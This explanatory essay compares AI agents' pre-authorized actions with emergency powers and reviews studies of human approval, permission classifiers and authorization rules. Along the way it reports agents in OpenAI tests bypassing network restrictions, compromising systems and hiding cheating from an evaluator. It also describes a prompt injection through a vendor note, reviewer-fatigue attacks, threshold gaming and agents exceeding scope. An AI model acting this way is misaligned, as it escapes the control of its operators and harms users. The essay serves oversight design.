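# When AI systems may act on pre-authorized triggers: rules tested against the record of emergency powers

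## What a standing authorization is, and why emergency powers are the comparison

A standing authorization is permission, given in advance, to take certain actions whenever a stated condition holds, with nobody approving the action at the time. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, can work under such permissions. For example, a company might let an agent that monitors its servers shut down any machine on which it detects an intrusion. If the agent detects one at 3 a.m., it shuts the machine down, and the staff find out when they come in. The alternative is per-action approval, where a person approves or rejects each action just before the agent would take it. In the server example, that person would have to be awake, and the intruder would have access to the machine until the person answered.

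An emergency power is a standing authorization that a government may use only after someone has declared a crisis or found that one exists. Lawmakers have granted such powers in advance since the Roman Republic, so there is a long record of how governments have used them. The AI cases are few and recent, which is the main reason to compare them with that record.

### The five parts

The server permission has five parts: a trigger, a determination, a scope, an expiry date and a review. The trigger is the condition that brings the authorization into force, here an intrusion. The determination is the decision, by a person or a machine, that the condition now holds. These two are easy to confuse, but the company wrote the trigger in advance, in general words, while the determination is made at night, on evidence that might fit an intruder or an engineer working late. The scope is the set of actions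 the authorization permits, with its limits on amount, target and reversibility. For example, it may let the agent shut down one machine but not all of them, or shut a machine down but not wipe its disk. The expiry date, set in legislation by a sunset clause, is when the power ends unless someone renews it. The review is the examination of the act afterwards. It may end in ratification, which is later approval that treats the act as if it had been authorized from the start. If the agent shut down two machines when its permission covered one, the company can ratify the extra shutdown or refuse to.

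Microsoft's security product Defender is a working version of the 3 a.m. case. It can cut a workstation off from the network without human approval. In an incident Microsoft describes at QNET, a direct-selling company, a user had opened a malicious file and two detection engines raised alerts in the same second. The software took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose isolation, and 128 seconds after the first detection the machine could communicate only with Defender. The trigger is the software's high-confidence verdict that an attacker has compromised the device, and the scope is that one workstation. Isolation expires automatically, staff can lift it sooner, and an audit log records the action for review. Microsoft puts the precision of these verdicts at 99%, so about one isolation in a hundred would hit a machine that nobody had attacked. Both the precision figure and the QNET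 account come from Microsoft, which chose to publish the case.

The time limit in Defender covers each isolation but not the permission to isolate. A customer gives that permission by having the feature enabled, and Microsoft mentions no date on which it lapses. American emergency law has the same gap. A declared national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, but the statutes it activates stay on the books. A permission with no expiry date can outlast the reasons for giving it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to agents still working on orders from people who have since moved on to other things.

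It can be hard to tell whether a system runs on standing authorization or per-action approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Some approved every action themselves. Others used what amounts to a permission classifier, a separate AI model that checks each action an agent proposes and lets it through or blocks it. The rest wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Only "allow" is a standing authorization. This group set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which postpones the decision to per-action approval.

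Standing permission and case-by-case authorization can also operate together. In the design set out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a trading agent may keep standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000 each, but every order still needs its own authorization. The system can hold an order until a required condition is met, or escalate it to a person.

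### Emergency powers as standing authorizations

Rome had an early and very strict version. Only the Senate could declare an emergency. The consuls, the two heads of government, then appointed a dictator, who could not be a serving consul and held power for at most six months. This kept the decision to declare an emergency separate from the use of the power. In exchange for these limits, the Romans gave up most checks during the term, and neither the tribunes nor other magistrates could veto the dictator's decisions.

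The United States relies on standby statutes, which Congress has passed since the founding and which lie dormant until a crisis occurs. *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Goitein 2024), testimony to a Senate committee, counts more than 130 statutory powers that a president unlocks by declaring a national emergency. Goitein uses the term "pseudo-emergency powers" for laws that need no such declaration, such as the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops to suppress domestic violence. The server agent resembles this case because it acts without announcing anything first.

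Presidents have claimed emergency powers that Congress did not give them. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the government argued in part that a president has inherent power to do what an emergency requires, but the Supreme Court struck the seizure down. Goitein concludes that under the statutory system a president has only the emergency powers that Congress granted beforehand, which is also the rule an operator would want for an agent.

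*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, sorts these arrangements by whether a legal order has one set of rules or two. On a monist view, the same rules apply in calm and in crisis. On a dualist view, a second set applies in exceptional situations, so a great deal depends on who may declare a situation exceptional. Their "neo-Roman" model is dualist. The constitution gives someone, usually an elected president, extraordinary powers that end with the emergency. They place the current French constitution here, along with that of Weimar Germany, whose Article 48 let the president take emergency measures. In their "legislative" model, the legislature responds to a threat by passing ordinary statutes, which do not lapse when the threat recedes. Britain did this with its anti-terrorism acts, and the United States did it with the PATRIOT Act.

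An operator faces the same choice after an incident. It can follow the legislative model and widen the agent's everyday permissions, a change that tends to last, or it can write a wider permission that applies only while a trigger condition holds. American standby statutes combine the two models, because a legislature writes them and a declaration activates them.

Some dualists would leave crises outside the law altogether. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist, thought nobody could foresee a crisis well enough to write rules for it. Others hold that an official who breaks the law in a crisis and answers for it later damages ordinary law less than a clause permitting the breach would. An AI agent in that official's position would have no standing authorization, though its action might be ratified afterward.

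For comparing one emergency constitution with another, the most useful scheme comes from the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018). The elements they compare line up closely with the five parts:

| Part of a standing authorization | What to ask of an emergency constitution | The server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which conditions justify an emergency? | A detected intrusion |
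| Determination | Who may declare it, and who must agree? | The agent, alone |
| Scope | Which extra powers follow? | Shutting down a machine |
| Expiry date | Who may end it, or does it lapse? | Whatever term the company sets |
| Review | Who monitors the legality of the measures? | Staff, the next morning |

They also raise the question of who exercises the powers. The answer is less simple for an AI agent than for a president, who can be named.

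Bjørnskov and Voigt turn part of this into an index between 0 and 1. Half of it measures how hard an emergency is to declare: how many actors must take part in declaring it, how many must consent, and how many kinds of situation the constitution lists. The other half measures what the government gains, such as power to suspend basic rights, dissolve parliament, censor the press or expropriate property. The average score rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011. Kazakhstan lets the head of the executive declare an emergency without anyone's approval, while in Liberia both chambers of the legislature must approve. The server agent is closer to the Kazakh case, because it needs nobody's approval to invoke its emergency authority.

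In companion work, Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments declare emergencies more often when it is easier to do so. They also find that countries with no emergency provisions are more likely to declare emergencies than otherwise similar countries that have them. These are correlations across countries and apply only loosely to software, but the second finding is a reason to doubt that refusing every standing authorization would remove the pressure to act.

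### The medical directive as a rival comparison

Goitein offers a different comparison for standby statutes, calling them "akin to an advance medical directive", in which patients state which treatments they would accept or refuse once they can no longer decide for themselves. Congress similarly guesses what a president might need in a crisis that moves too fast for Congress to act.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, applies the idea to military autonomous systems. A cyber countermeasure reacts faster than anyone can follow, and an undersea surveillance vehicle does so little for so long that its supervisors stop paying attention. In both cases a person watching at the moment of action contributes little, so Devitt moves the decision earlier. The commander, with lawyers and technical experts, runs the system in simulation, slowing fast systems down and speeding slow ones up until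 people can follow each choice. The commander then signs an "advance control directive", which covers, among other things, the authorized missions and their limits, the conditions the system can work in, who is responsible for which functions, and the records that a later review will need. Devitt's less controversial examples include autonomous counter-cyber operations, which are close to the server case.

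Devitt concedes several problems with the analogy. Medical directives have a poor record. Researchers have mostly failed to link them to outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations beforehand are detailed enough to cover what happens. Also, unlike a patient, a commander is not deciding what happens to her own body. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to the functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine cannot change its mind or depart from the authorized actions. That may be adequate for a torpedo, but it describes current AI agents badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in internal tests at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another AI company, Hugging Face, with no human directing the individual steps.

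The medical comparison does help in judging how an authorization is signed. A directive carries more weight when the patient understood the options and discussed them with doctors more than once, and misleading information can undermine it. Devitt holds commanders to the same standard, which would also be sensible for a company that enables an automatic response with a single click.

It offers much less guidance on what happens later. A president who declares an emergency gains power over other people and can declare another emergency next year, whereas doctors who find that a patient can no longer decide gain no power over anyone else. Under the president's conditions, two problems arise that are rare in medicine. Threshold gaming means arranging facts, reports or actions so that a trigger appears met, or a limit appears respected, against the rule's purpose. Normalization means that a permission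 meant for exceptional cases becomes the ordinary way of acting. An AI agent is closer to the president than to the doctor in this respect. When the server agent finds the intrusion, its own finding gives it the right to act, and the emergency route may be the shorter one for an agent with a task to finish.

### Where an AI agent differs from a government

A standing authorization is structured like an emergency power, though the two are less alike in who holds them. In both cases, the people who grant the power write its terms before they know the facts and are absent when it is used. Often the holder decides whether the terms apply.

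Presidents and ministers can lose office, and they face elections, courts and the opinion of colleagues. An AI agent is harder to control because it has no office to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether the usual remedies for an unfaithful human agent would work on an AI system, since rewards may not change how it goes about its goals and it is unclear how anyone would impose a fine or social disgrace on it. Any deterrence has to work on the people who deploy it. However, an agent has no fixed term and no legal claim to its powers, so its operator can withdraw a permission without winning a vote.

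Agents that can copy themselves are even harder to control. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who agrees to let an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI calls about unauthorized use of a defense contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks the law would then face. One is to tie each act to a responsible human. The other is to sort the agents into units stable enough that a sanction can reach the right one. They propose a new kind of corporation, owned by people and run by AI systems. An act would count as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate.

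Nothing like that certificate exists in ordinary practice. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agents can now create other agents with no registration and no record of each one's legal authority, and the responsible person may not know that the new agent exists. It matters in practice whether a standing authorization extends to an agent's copies, because if it does, a limit of one machine per agent doesn't cap the total number of machines. Copying also lets the operator test the same agent in thousands of staged intrusions before granting it any authority, which no country can do with a president.

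Agents can also act far more often than governments declare emergencies. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014, which gives historians plenty to study but is a very small sample for statistics. An agent may make thousands of determinations in a day, so its operator can measure the error rate within a week and adjust the trigger. That makes control easier in this respect, but nobody can review every act, and small error rates and small limits add up. At 99% precision, a thousand isolations would cut off about ten healthy machines. A thousand trades at $10,000 each come to $10 million, even though each trade is within the limit. An agent's scope therefore needs a cap on the total as well as on each act.

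Operators of AI systems should have more complete records to review than cabinets leave, because software can log every command and cabinet minutes are partial. But the OpenAI incident shows that records alone do not give an operator control. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers there saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July, and that the agents had tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator. A complete log makes review easier only if the agent cannot write to it and somebody reads it.

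The off switch is the largest advantage an operator has over a legislature, but it too depends on people. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, where someone could stop the system, from institutional control, where an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. At 3 a.m., the company with the server agent has technical control but probably lacks institutional control. At QNET, it took about two minutes to get from alert to isolation. An isolated workstation can go back on the network in the morning, so a late decision does little harm. Switching the agent off can't restore a wiped disk or reverse a completed payment, so people control those actions only if they step in beforehand, when they write the authorization's scope or approve the action itself.

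## What live human approval catches and what it misses

A standing authorization removes the check that a person would make just before an agent acts, so the protection lost depends on how much that check catches. In three experiments from 2026, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the actions they should have stopped.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment concerns Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before it edits a file or runs most commands. In auto mode, a permission classifier takes the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which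 behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier let through, so having a person check behind it would have raised the total from 937 to 943, or about half a percentage point.

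Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already reached 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. Either way, a long session can't explain why testers refused only 17% early on.

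In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave a figure of 93% five months earlier. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve without checking, because a careful user would approve every command if all of them were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when asked about the direction of their project. But people also reject plans for being clumsy or irrelevant, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

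Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

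This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in skill or in the work they do. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto-mode percentage falls even if auto mode is no safer.

The experiment has limits too. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have approved commands more readily than people with something to lose, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

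In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier works better than constantly clicking to approve commands, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous ones through. He also wants independent confirmation that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. That advice is compatible with a 13.6% catch rate only if such reviews are rare enough to get real attention. For everything else, users now have to select manual approval, because auto mode is the starting mode in recent versions, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

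### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions on permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant clicking uses up the time an agent is supposed to save.

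These are self-reports, and probably flattering ones. About three quarters also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two thirds at requests they didn't expect. A clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session ought to trigger that extra care, yet six out of seven of Anthropic's testers approved it. Perhaps many people intend to look harder at unusual prompts but no longer read closely enough to notice them.

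Attention doesn't help much when the approval prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompting them, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script, for example, authorizes whatever code the script contains. OpenAI likewise reports that users of its coding agent, Codex, approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

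More prompts can therefore mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as a budget and compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because each referral leaves less attention for the next. This result comes from a model without human subjects, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. Attackers could exploit the same effect. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down until they approve without looking, or that give them a harmless-looking summary.

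### When users write the rules

If people are bad at answering prompts, they might do better by deciding in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with the three designs described earlier: 34 participants approved every action, 44 had an automated reviewer, and 35 wrote standing rules. The simulated agent handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Its tasks required 11 of the 18 actions. The other 7 were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for:

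- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was traveling
- reading the user's bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages

People who approved every action blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% for those with the automated reviewer and 40% for those who wrote their own rules. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the per-action group and 14.5 points less than the automated-reviewer group. The first difference is well supported, but the second was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

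The rules did worse because most of them, 114, were set to "ask", which left the decision to the participant. The agent attempted 245 overreaching actions across the 35 participants who wrote rules. "Never" rules stopped 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The agent asked participants about the other 199, and they approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

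The rule-writers also approved a larger share of the overreaching requests they saw, 67% compared with 40% in the per-action group and 46% in the automated group. Selection may explain some of this gap, because participants strict enough to write "never" rules no longer saw the requests they would have refused. But it can't explain the rule-writers' lower blocking rate, which counts the actions that "never" rules stopped. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

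Both actions in the private data category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". When the agent then asked those 23 people, 15 let it read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. However, participants did not know what would come up that day, and the few "never" rules they wrote also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

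The automated reviewer in this experiment could not block actions. It let 8 run and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaching ones. Participants then approved almost half of the overreaching actions. If the reviewer had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

Yan's participants earned $10 for about eleven minutes of a scripted day in which no real money or messages were at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the gaps were slightly larger among the initial, randomized participants. The experiment provides only narrow evidence about standing authorizations because just 26 rules settled anything in advance. It mostly tested people who could have decided beforehand but put the decision off.

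### Why the catch rates differ

People asked to approve each action stopped 60% of the bad ones in Yan's experiment and 14% in Anthropic's. A third experiment helps explain the difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs.

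| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action group | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people outside the software industry | 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design |
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| What was wrong | A clearly dangerous command | An action beyond the assigned task | A breach of the user's instructions |
| Share stopped | 14% | 60% | 45% to 76%, depending on the prompt |

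Both the number of prompts and the rarity of bad ones matter. In the two smaller experiments, something was wrong with every second or third request, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command, in some cases after more than 50 others. Real work is closer to Anthropic's setting, and Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. Fatigue within a session explains only part of the gap, though, because Anthropic's testers caught 17% at the start, already far below Yan's participants.

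The testers were also writing code, so permission prompts interrupted their work, whereas Yan's participants had no job except to supervise. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, with the recipient or the amount of money, while the testers saw a command they had to interpret.

Hossain and colleagues tested how the design of an approval prompt affects people's decisions. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, 43% when it added the exact details, and 33% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done so far. A fourth design combined the facts in the log into one statement of the consequence, and unsafe approvals fell to 24%, though with 20 people per design that last drop could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the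 statement of the consequence, a difference of almost half an hour over a hundred prompts. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

The studies also differ in the kind of danger they tested. Some of the agent's overreach in Yan's study was harmless or even welcome. Of the 34 people in the per-action group, 30 let the agent call the airport, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Because approving an action in that study was not always a mistake, the 60% catch rate may understate how closely people were paying attention. Nobody could defend the command in Anthropic's study as harmless or welcome, which makes that study's low catch rate more striking.

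The effect of expertise is harder to judge. Professional testers should recognize a dangerous command more easily than laypeople, yet they had by far the lowest catch rate. They may have been more used to clicking through prompts, but nobody has tested both groups on the same requests. The comparison does support asking people for approval rarely, about actions that matter, and in words that state the consequence. Approval under those conditions may well be worth having, but an operator who stops asking people to approve a stream of bare commands loses very little protection.

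Even an attentive reviewer can miss harm that builds up over several steps. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. When a violation depended on several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement of consequences. A standing authorization that lists permitted actions one by one has the same weakness.

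### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems but does not specify how much that oversight must catch. High-risk systems are those in certain regulated products or for certain sensitive uses, including biometric identification. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

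Article 14 generally does not require a person to approve each action. A standing authorization can satisfy it if somebody is watching and able to step in. The server agent that acts while the staff are asleep would have trouble meeting that condition, if it counted as high-risk at all.

Article 14 does cover the problem that the experiments measured. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, described as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on what a system produces. Awareness is a weak remedy, since a third of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues knew that they had grown less careful. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and an operator could meet its wording on automation bias with a training session. The operator would learn much more by occasionally slipping a known bad request into the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers.

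For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, the article is stricter and comes close to per-action approval. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two checks are. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%. The gain would be smaller if fatigue made them miss the same errors, or if the second reviewer trusted the first. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because checking a face is a different task from reading a command. The requirement does not bind systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although authorities in these areas are among the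 most likely to act on a match.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

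## How rules and classifiers decide what an AI agent may do unasked

An agent that works without per-action approval still needs a check on what it does. In current products that check is usually fixed rules backed by a permission classifier, and Claude Code is the best-documented example. A good test case is one of Anthropic's own incidents, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it can exist on the user's own computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

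### From the request to the command

Auto mode applies fixed rules first. The user or the user's employer writes them in advance, and each one assigns "allow", "ask" or "deny" to commands that match a pattern. "Deny" blocks the command in every mode, "ask" prompts a person even in auto mode, and "allow" runs the command at once. These rules are predictable, but they match the wording of a command, so a rule that allows branch deletions applies equally to an abandoned branch and to one a colleague is still using.

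Users also tend to write allow rules too broadly. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Many of those rules let nearly any command through. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

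If no rule matches, Claude Code automatically approves read-only actions and edits to files in the agent's working folder. Developers can usually undo these edits because they keep earlier versions of their files. Claude Code does not automatically approve edits to protected files, which include the agent's own configuration. Deleting branches on a shared server is neither kind of action, so the command goes to the classifier.

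Anthropic expects the classifier to block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action is hard to reverse. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. It might ask the user which branches to delete. The user has to name them, since Anthropic's documentation warns that approving a type of action in general terms does not authorize any action. Each approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

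Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If a user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the review has taken place. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code can lose it when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

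The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, whatever the user says in conversation. Anthropic calls these "hard denies", and they cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own hard denies. Claude Code has a separate process for commands that delete critical folders, such as a user's home folder or the whole file system. By default, it prompts the user to approve the command and refuses it if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further such deletions immediately.

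The last step is a fallback to a person. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In March 2026, Anthropic described this as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. At that time, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the run now continues without the blocked action. Only blocks count toward the limits, so the fallback doesn't catch dangerous actions that the classifier approves.

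### What the classifier works from

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and a file of project instructions that the user maintains. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of commands, since a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

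Anthropic supplies the classifier's instructions, and customers can adjust what they treat as trusted, what they block and which exceptions they allow. By default, anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

The classifier decides in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions, reasoning step by step. It reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, a trade-off that Anthropic in effect accepted.

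### A function that refuses when anything is missing

A classifier can give different answers to the same question on different days. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a check that cannot, because it contains no AI model:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

- T is the tool call, meaning the action the agent proposes, with its details and context.
- P is the agent's "passport", a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits.
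- Π is the policy, a set of rules for that kind of action.
- D is the decision: ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE, which refers the action to a person.
- L is a signed log entry that records the call and the decision.

The function runs its tests in a fixed order. It denies the call if the passport is not active or doesn't list this kind of action, if no policy for the action exists, or if the agent's identity has not passed a strict enough check. Next it compares the call with each rule in the policy, such as a maximum payment of $5,000, and denies it if any rule is broken. If the passport requires a person's approval, the function returns ESCALATE. If the call passes every test and needs no approval, the function returns ALLOW.

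Uchibeke tested the function in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making forbidden transfers. With a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. With the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a $0 limit. The contest shows that persuading the model doesn't change the function's output, but not that anyone can solve the harder problem of writing a policy that permits useful work and still stops every harmful call.

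Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, is open about its gaps. The first version specifies ESCALATE but doesn't implement it. It also evaluates each call alone, so small permitted payments can still add up. And a deterministic function is only as reliable as its inputs, so if the policy permits an action during an intrusion, something else has to establish that an intrusion is happening.

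### Confidence that rises with severity

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, allow for that uncertainty. They define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. In the simple version, an action is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions. In the version for uncertain cases, the system must be sufficiently confident that it meets all four:

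Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K] ≥ α(R(a))

- a is the proposed action.
- σ(a) means that the action is what the request asked for.
- ε(a) means that it rests on acceptable evidence, for example a current record and not an old one.
- π(a) means that it follows a permitted method.
- ι(a) means that the agent has the institution's authority to take it.
- K is the written terms that define these four conditions, and h is the history of the task so far.
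- R(a) is the severity of the action.
- α is the required confidence, which may rise with severity but never falls.

The symbol ∧ means "and", and Pr is the probability that all four conditions hold, given h and K. Requiring all four together is stricter than testing each one separately. If each condition has a 97% probability and the four are independent, the probability that all four hold is only about 89%.

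Armesto and Kolb say that an agent should act inside the envelope, ask at the boundary, and escalate or abstain outside it. In their example, a travel agent may hold a domestic fare that costs up to $200 more than the original. It asks about an increase close to $200, and it must not change an international trip without approval. The formula doesn't specify how close to $200 an increase must be before the agent asks, so the operator has to choose.

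The framework comes with no experiments, but other evidence supports setting the threshold outside the agent. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents vague instructions and turned off confirmation prompts. In 56% to 68% of the runs where the agents acted, they hit a wrong target or exceeded their scope. They were barely less likely to act when the same task was moved from a contained system to a shared one, where mistakes affect other people.

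### A rule for isolating a server

The server agent described earlier could shut machines down. A more cautious company might only let it isolate them, as Microsoft's Defender does with workstations. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the rule | Term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence that an attacker controls the server |
| Permitted action | Isolating that server, and nothing else |
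| Number | Three servers in any 24 hours |
| Cost | Up to $2,000 of estimated downtime per isolation |
| Duration | Four hours, unless staff extend it |
| Reversibility | Staff can reconnect the server with one command |
| Required confidence | 90% if the cost is at most $500, 97% if it is higher |

At 3 a.m. the agent is 95% confident that an attacker controls a test server, above the required 90%. Four hours of downtime would cost $200, at $50 an hour, and the agent has isolated nothing else that day. The case is within its pre-authorized limits, so the agent isolates the server and logs the action.

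Suppose the same evidence points to the server that takes customers' orders, where an hour of downtime costs $450. Isolating it for four hours would cost $1,800, which is under the cap but requires 97% confidence. The agent is only 95% confident, so it pages the engineer on call. The company could also let the agent isolate the server for one hour while it waits, since 95% is enough for a $450 action. Repeated one-hour isolations would have to count as one longer isolation, or the agent could keep renewing them without ever reaching 97%.

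In a third case, the agent is 99.9% sure that the test server is compromised and proposes to wipe its disk. It may not do so, however confident it is, because the rule permits only isolation. Wiping the disk could also destroy evidence that staff need to learn how the attacker got in.

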